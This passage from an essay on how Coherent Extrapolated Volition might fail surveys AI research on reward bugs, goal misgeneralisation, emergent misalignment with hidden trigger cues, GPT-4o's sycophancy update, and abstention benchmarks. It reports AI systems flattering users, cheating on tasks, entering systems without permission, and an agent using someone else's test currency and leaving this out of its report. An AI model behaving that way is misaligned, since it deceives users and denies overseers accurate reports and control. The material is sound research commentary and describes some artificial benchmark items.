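While reorganising its code, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. The total reward included the penalty, so this reversal alone would have rewarded the model for departing from natural language and produced gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty itself. Because the penalty was reversed twice, it still kept the text natural, while the score stayed reversed.

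These numbers are invented for illustration. In each of the last three columns, the model learns to write whatever has the highest total.

| Continuation | Score | Penalty | As intended | Total reversed | Total and penalty reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful sentence | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Obscene sentence | −3 | 1 | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 50 | −51 | 51 | −49 |

In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a bug reversed the sign of the reward for a model trained to continue passages of text. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the passage. The team was asleep and noticed only after training had finished. The report calls the result "maximally bad output" and suggests letting any rater stop the training, as workers can stop a Toyota production line by pulling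 a cord.

The GPT-2 bug is a clear counterexample to the premise that a faulty objective makes an AI incompetent. It reversed the model's goal but preserved the part of the objective that kept its writing fluent. A CEV could fail in the same way if an error corrupted its account of people's wishes but left its planning intact. The premise does hold for some faults, since a single reversal would have produced harmless gibberish. We can't tell from one accident which kind of fault is more likely in a CEV. The harm was trivial because GPT-2 could only write text and the team could delete it.

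The same project produced a much milder failure. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 human choices. They wanted accurate summaries, but the people making the choices seem to have checked mainly whether a summary copied the original, because that was quick. The model learned to copy whole sentences. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit, although the researchers thought the human-written ones were better.

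This wrong objective did little damage. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that 29 of the news summaries and 26 of the Reddit summaries were accurate, compared with 6 out of 30 for the original model. Copying is a poor way to summarise, but it keeps the facts right. A CEV with this kind of fault might also leave people better off than before, if pursuing the wrong goal gave them most of what they wanted.

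### The right reward and the wrong goal

An AI can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ignored it and skilfully made its way to the end. It had apparently learned to go right, which had always earned the same reward as fetching the coin.

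Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and they think it might be more dangerous than incompetence, which can only cause accidents.

They found the same pattern in other games. One agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese. Another, trained to fetch a yellow line, later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A third earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce during training, and when they became plentiful, the agent often collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although this earned it nothing extra. A faulty CEV might similarly pursue money for its own sake, although people usually want it for what it can buy.

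Later experiments confirmed the CoinRun result. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent ran straight past the coin when it could have stopped for it, so it may have got the coin more often only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Researchers also found that the problem can be easy to fix. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the agent by placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. A different kind of agent in the *CoinRun* experiments kept learning in the new levels without any information about rewards there. It learned to seek the coin, and would turn back for it where the standard agent got stuck. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization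 via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimise their worst-case regret, meaning the furthest they could fall short of the best possible result.

Nobody can yet reliably predict which goal an agent will learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as an open problem and studies agents from more than 100 training procedures, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows theoretically that an AI trained on people's evaluations of its answers may learn to predict the evaluations instead of learning to be honest, even if every evaluation during training was correct. Similarly, an AI trained for CEV on its programmers' feedback might learn to predict what they would approve of instead of learning to extrapolate volitions.

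Moving the coin works because it shows the agent a case where the two goals lead to different places. The builders of a CEV would need similar cases for what people would wish after fifty years of reflection, and they don't have any. They could at least vary the cases they can check, such as what people think after a month of study, and hope that what the system learns from them also applies to longer reflection.

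These agents were small neural networks playing simple games, and missing a coin harmed no one. A superintelligence would be much better at working out that its designers had cared about the coin but, as Loosemore's critics argued, it might not be motivated by that knowledge.

### Bad code and bad advice

Training a language model to do one thing badly can make it behave badly elsewhere, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the answers did not warn of them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

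Betley's team also trained two sets of control models. One set learned from secure answers to the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure answers, but the users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither set became broadly misaligned in the original tests, so training on insecure code does not always have this effect. Betley's team suggested that the requests made the difference because they gave the model a harmless reason to write insecure code.

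Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got similar results in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not cause this misalignment. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more of it than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying because engineers are more likely to miss subtle errors in their data.

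The rate of harmful answers varies widely between models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Wang and colleagues cite work in which a 14-billion-parameter model reached 40% while 99% of its answers remained coherent, which is further evidence that an AI can acquire bad aims without becoming incompetent. But in *Activation Oracles* (2025), where half the training data was ordinary conversations, only one of six smaller models became significantly misaligned, at 18%.

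These rates come from different tests, so they are only roughly comparable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) cites research in which the measured rate changed substantially when researchers re-scored the same answers with a different judge. The paper also points out that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability, so some of what looks like malice may be incompetence.

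One popular explanation is that the training brings out a character the model had already learned from human writing, which is full of villains. A villain is likely to give bad advice, so training a model on bad advice makes it behave more like a villain in other ways too.

Wang and colleagues tested this by separating GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million features and looking for those that became more active after the bad training. One normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made an ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned version improved the answers. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features in four other models to web stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing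 Persona Subspace* (2026) found that misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0% when the part of a model's activity that represents such characters was blocked throughout the bad training.

The explanation is still disputed. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the bad behaviour but found that some of the internal changes other researchers had linked to it did not consistently accompany it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misalignment affected some questions much more than others. The researchers also looked for a training method that kept the damage narrow while teaching the task equally well, but did not find one.

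Other errors stayed fairly narrow. Models that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Mixing good examples with bad ones also reduced misalignment. With code, even mild misalignment appeared only when three quarters of the examples were insecure, but with health advice, it appeared when a quarter were bad.

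The damage can also be easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o that had learned from insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on 120 examples of correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5%. Rao and colleagues saw an equally quick recovery in a smaller model, but then noticed that their good examples were much longer than their bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the quick recovery disappeared.

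A model that seems to have recovered may still be faulty. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code, with ordinary conversations either mixed in or added afterwards. They then asked the usual test questions twice, once normally and once with an instruction to format the answer like computer code. This instruction served as a cue because it resembled the insecure code examples.

| Model | Training | Misaligned answers, normal questions | Misaligned answers, with the cue |
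|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% insecure code, 80% conversations | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% insecure code, 80% conversations | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o | 90% insecure code, 10% conversations | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% insecure code, 10% conversations | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code, then 10,000 conversations | near 0% | 0.41% |

A harmless-looking cue can trigger misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. It gave no misaligned answers to the normal test questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its replies were misaligned. GPT-4.1 models trained to write insecure code for teaching, one of the original controls, gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions came with a similar explanation about a class.

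A team testing a CEV could be misled in the same way. The system might give sensible answers about everything the team thought to ask and go wrong only in situations that resemble a bad part of its training. Later training on good examples might hide the fault from the tests without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues did find that such training helps (the 0.41% rate in the last row is far below the others), but a CEV may get only one chance to make its largest decisions.

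Emergent misalignment is strong evidence against assuming that errors in training stay small. It is weaker evidence that a slight mistake in a CEV would spread, because these experiments used hundreds or thousands of deliberately bad examples. When Wang and colleagues trained models on ordinary human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. The effect may also depend on how language models learn to imitate characters. A CEV would need to know a lot about villains to understand people, but a design that kept this knowledge separate from its goal might not start behaving like a villain.

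### Failures in use

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that led the model to flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's use of memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

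A thumbs-up records what someone likes at that moment, so it is closer to Fred's decision than to his volition. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of the model changes over time. This is an example of Goodhart's law. Under OpenAI's written principles, the model was not supposed to flatter people. Fortune (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who found it concerning that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

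OpenAI had some warning before the release, because a few expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests, none of which specifically measured flattery, looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version, so the company released it. VentureBeat (2025) reported widespread complaints afterwards, including that the model supported people's delusions and destructive ideas.

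OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and its own monitoring had made the problem clear. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's flattering model stayed competent throughout. The change to its rewards had looked like an improvement, and it affected a service with 500 million weekly users. OpenAI could undo the damage because it still had the old version, users were free to complain, and the model did nothing to prevent its replacement. Under Yudkowsky's CEV, people could not make such a correction after launch. A CEV that gave people what they immediately liked might receive few complaints, just as the flattering model did well in its trial. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)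 describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

In 2026, AI agents at several laboratories exceeded their authority. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all acknowledged cases in which their models entered real computer systems without permission during research or testing. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes an agent that wondered whether it could ethically use someone else's test currency, used it anyway and left this out of its report. OpenAI found out three months later. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes an October study in which agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. These agents were carrying out ordinary tasks, so their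 behaviour can't show how a CEV would treat humanity, but a capable AI evidently won't always stop and ask when it has doubts.

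## Experiments on whether systems notice that they do not know

A fallback that starts when an AI is uncertain can help only if the AI detects its own uncertainty. Yudkowsky's 2004 ban on guessing depends on this, and so do the proofs that an AI can stay safe by asking a mentor for help. Researchers have tested many language models for this ability, nearly always with questions for which they already knew the right response.

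The tests measure three abilities. Abstaining means declining to give a definite answer, for example by replying "I don't know" or asking for a missing fact. Calibration means that stated confidence matches accuracy, so answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Detecting unfamiliar cases means identifying questions that fall outside what the model has learned.

A system can have one of these abilities without the others. A model that states 97% confidence on every question and gets 97% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but it can't pick out the 3% it got wrong, and a fallback set to start when confidence drops below 90% would never start. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) finds that doubting an answer and recognising an unanswerable question depend on different signals, so a single cutoff on uncertainty isn't enough for both. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests how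 models handle unfamiliar cases by asking them about concepts that do not exist, and finds that their behaviour reliably predicts how they handle rare but real concepts.

### Questions with no answer

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 language models on 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions are of six kinds. In this table, the example about the dog comes from the paper and the others are invented:

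| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | How many fish have ever lived in this river? |
| It assumes something false | Why does the river flow uphill? |
| The answer may have changed since training | Who won last week's council election? |
| The answer depends on taste | Is the river prettier than the lake? |
| A necessary fact is missing | My dog needs 5 mg of a drug per kilogram. How much should I give her? |
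| The intention is unclear | Is the bank safe? |

The models did well only on the first kind. Their scores ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Larger Llama models were hardly better at abstaining than the smallest, although some had about fifty times as many parameters.

Training models to reason at length made them worse at declining to answer when they should. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were based on. The reasoning models were more accurate on questions that had answers, but they abstained 24% less on average when they should have. This happened even on mathematics problems from which the researchers had deleted the information needed to solve them. The models often invented the missing information. More time to reason improved accuracy further but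 generally left abstention unchanged or reduced it.

The models' written reasoning often contained doubts that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models have some internal signal of whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. Engineers might be able to use that signal to trigger a fallback instead of waiting for the AI to report its doubts, but an AI without the signal would still proceed.

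These models date from 2024 and early 2025. A small language model classified each response as abstaining or not, and its classifications matched human judgements 88% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a carefully written instruction to abstain in such cases made the models abstain more often, but they doubted that this fixed the underlying problem.

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident falsehoods to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text, which includes facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, because it can't work them out from anything else.

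Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know these birthdays. But most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing scores higher on average whenever there is any chance of being right. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, while the tenth could give partial credit.

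A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If *p* is the chance of being right, a guess earns on average

p − (1 − p) × penalty

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a guess at 30% confidence is worth 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4, so the model scores higher by not answering. A penalty of t/(1 − t) makes guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, so the penalty should be 1 for a threshold of 50% and 9 for a threshold of 90%.

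| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for the most widely used tests to state the penalties for wrong answers. They argue that adding a few special tests for honesty will achieve little while the main tests still reward bluffing.

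Some experiments support this arithmetical argument about incentives. Kirichenko and colleagues followed one family of models through successive stages of training and found that the models became worse at abstaining in the last stage, which rewarded answers that a computer could check. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), researchers changed the reward to favour justified confidence and penalise overconfident errors. The model then reported low confidence in most of its remaining mistakes, and its reasoning was no less accurate. Overconfidence therefore seems to be at least partly a result of how companies train models, and something they can reduce.

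### Newer models

Reasoning models are better at stating their confidence than their record on abstention might suggest. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' stated confidence with their actual chance of being right. The correlation averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. This doesn't contradict Kirichenko and colleagues, because a model may give a sensible number when asked and still answer questions it should decline. But overconfidence in the 2026 study grew as the questions became harder, and a CEV would have to answer questions about people that are harder than any of these.

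The results for individual models are mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 200 questions to 15 models and scored them by the squared difference between their confidence and the outcome. Two models beat the human tester, but several reasonably accurate ones did worse than a baseline that guessed at random and reported its confidence accordingly. Newer models were not always better calibrated.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models read values from images of charts and tables. Anthropic's Fable 5 was underconfident, with 97.1% accuracy and an average confidence of 89.3%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident, with 84.3% accuracy and an average confidence of 97.8%. Only overconfidence would stop a fallback from starting when it should. Progress can also reverse between versions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often on factual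 questions than Mythos 5 did and gives more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

An AI that acts in the world needs to hold back from actions as well as answers. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks for AI agents with access to simulated email, files, bookings and bank accounts. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task but refuse or ask about the other, which differs in a single respect, such as a missing detail or a contradictory instruction. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so always acting or always refusing scores zero.

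The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did almost as well. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they should not have. They were no more careful when a task would change something than when it only required a report. In one case, seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

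Liu and colleagues found that in 74% of cases where a warning sign appeared partway through a task and the agent failed to stop, the sign was already in the information the agent had received. A CEV with this weakness could find evidence that its account of humanity was wrong and continue anyway, as some of the agents that exceeded their authority in the 2026 incidents did.

Liu and colleagues found that newer Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back than older ones, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek lines became better at acting and worse at holding back. More capable models will not necessarily hold back when they should, but developers can evidently improve this.

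The most favourable result comes from a more recent model. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested whether models can tell which uncertainties matter. In some tasks, one of a person's preferences is unknown, and in others, a group has not settled on its goal. The model should act if some action is acceptable on every possible reading, and otherwise ask a question.

Suppose the village's AI doesn't know whether people care more about the fish or the fields. The villagers would accept a sluice that is a quarter or half open if the fish matter more, and one that is half or fully open if the fields do. The AI can set the sluice half open without asking, because that is acceptable either way. If no setting were acceptable in both cases, it would have to ask.

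GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.57% of 4,320 tasks. Half of the tasks required it to ask a question or propose a change to impossible requirements, and it got only 18 of these 2,160 wrong. Its other 303 errors were on tasks where it should have acted without doing either. So it was far more likely to hold back needlessly than to go ahead when it shouldn't, which is the safer kind of error for a CEV.

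The rule that Li and colleagues tested also resembles CEV's search for coherence, since a CEV is supposed to act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. But their tasks listed the possible readings for the model, and the preference tasks had exactly two. A CEV would have to draw up the list itself. If the villagers' real concern was the level of the wells, an AI that had considered only fish and fields might find an action that suited both and take it without asking. The task format also affected the results. On another set of tasks, Astra handled both halves of a pair correctly 76.67% of the time at first, and 98.33% once the instructions specified what each response had to contain.

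### Asking what people want

Ordinary requests rarely come with a list of possible meanings. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked whether it is ambiguous, but rarely ask for clarification unprompted. Giving them relevant documents made them even less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models placed pieces according to a person's instructions. They asked more questions when less sure which piece the person meant, but the connection was weak, and GPT-5.5 asked too rarely to tell whether its questions came at the right times.

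Failing to ask for clarification is sometimes harmless. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people don't usually ask about ambiguous language either, and that most of the ambiguities it studied seemed to be deliberate shortcuts that did no harm. It also found that reasoning models were more likely to ask than other models. But not asking can hurt performance in longer tasks. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that agents with unclear goals would succeed about 15 percentage points more often if they got the clarification they needed.

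Training can improve this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models only told to ask would query everything or ask vague questions. They then rewarded a small model for asking when a question was ambiguous, and for choosing questions whose answers made the correct reply more likely. The trained model outperformed the best rival method, which used a larger model. An agent trained by a similar method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, including clear ones.

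In all these tests, the person had something definite in mind and could have explained it. Conflicts between values are closer to what a CEV would face, because people may be torn or disagree with each other. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Earlier researchers had put the same 14 choices to people, who went against the majority 17.3% of the time. Eight models each answered the whole set 60 times and departed from their own most common choice in 0.2% to 6.2% of answers.

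Dickerson and colleagues then gave the models the option of flipping a coin. People used this option across all the choices, but the models seldom did. When the researchers replaced the coin with other options, including "I need more information", the models rarely chose those either. A CEV that behaved like this would report firm agreement where humanity was divided, so it would not trigger the safe stop for incoherent wishes.

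Further training on about 4,000 human decisions made four smaller models give undecided answers much more often. But more than 60% of those answers came in cases where the person had made a definite choice, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person was undecided. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The experiment still shows that an AI can learn how often people are unsure without learning which cases they are unsure about.

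### No answer key for extrapolated wishes

Researchers could score these systems because they had something to compare them with. Kirichenko and colleagues knew which facts they had deleted, Li, Lin and colleagues used an exact computer program to work out the right decisions, and Dickerson and colleagues had records of people's choices. Nobody has a record of what humanity would want if it knew more and had grown up farther together.

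Nobody can check a CEV's calibration directly. If an AI is 90% confident in each of a thousand predictions about what people will think after a month of study, researchers can wait a month and see whether about 900 are right. If the predictions are about what people would think after fifty years of reflection, researchers couldn't tell whether 900 were right or only 500.

The missing answers also weaken the penalty that Kalai and colleagues recommend. Suppose that graders catch only a share *d* of wrong answers and mark the rest as correct. With a penalty of 1, a guess that has a 30% chance of being right then earns on average

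0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − d) − 0.7 × d = 1 − 1.4d

If the graders catch every error, the guess is worth −0.4, as before. If they catch half, it is worth 0.3, the same as with no penalty. The penalty discourages the guess only if the graders catch more than 71% of errors. A penalty of 9 would work even if they caught only 15%, but no penalty works on errors that nobody catches. Training might then teach a CEV to be cautious on questions people can check and to bluff on the rest.

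Kalai and colleagues exclude a related kind of error from their analysis. If someone asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones may look correct to anyone who sees only the question and the answer. Extrapolation depends heavily on such unstated meanings. The answer to "What would Fred want if he knew more?" depends on what he learns and which changes would still leave him Fred, so an AI can answer the wrong version of the question accurately and with justified confidence.

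Builders can still test some of a CEV's doubts without knowing the right answers. They could hide half of what the AI has learned about Fred, as Kirichenko and colleagues deleted facts from mathematics problems, and check whether its confidence falls. They could also give it two contradictory accounts of him. A system that remained as confident as before would be unsafe to launch. But passing would show only that the AI responds to gaps its builders know how to create. If the builders had defined "knowing more" badly, the AI could have all the information it needed, pass every such test and still reach the wrong answer.

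People's objections after launch might not reveal the mistake either. The extrapolation is supposed to differ from what the villagers want now, so their protests may not count against a claim about what they would eventually want. The AI could record their anger accurately and treat it as something they would outgrow.
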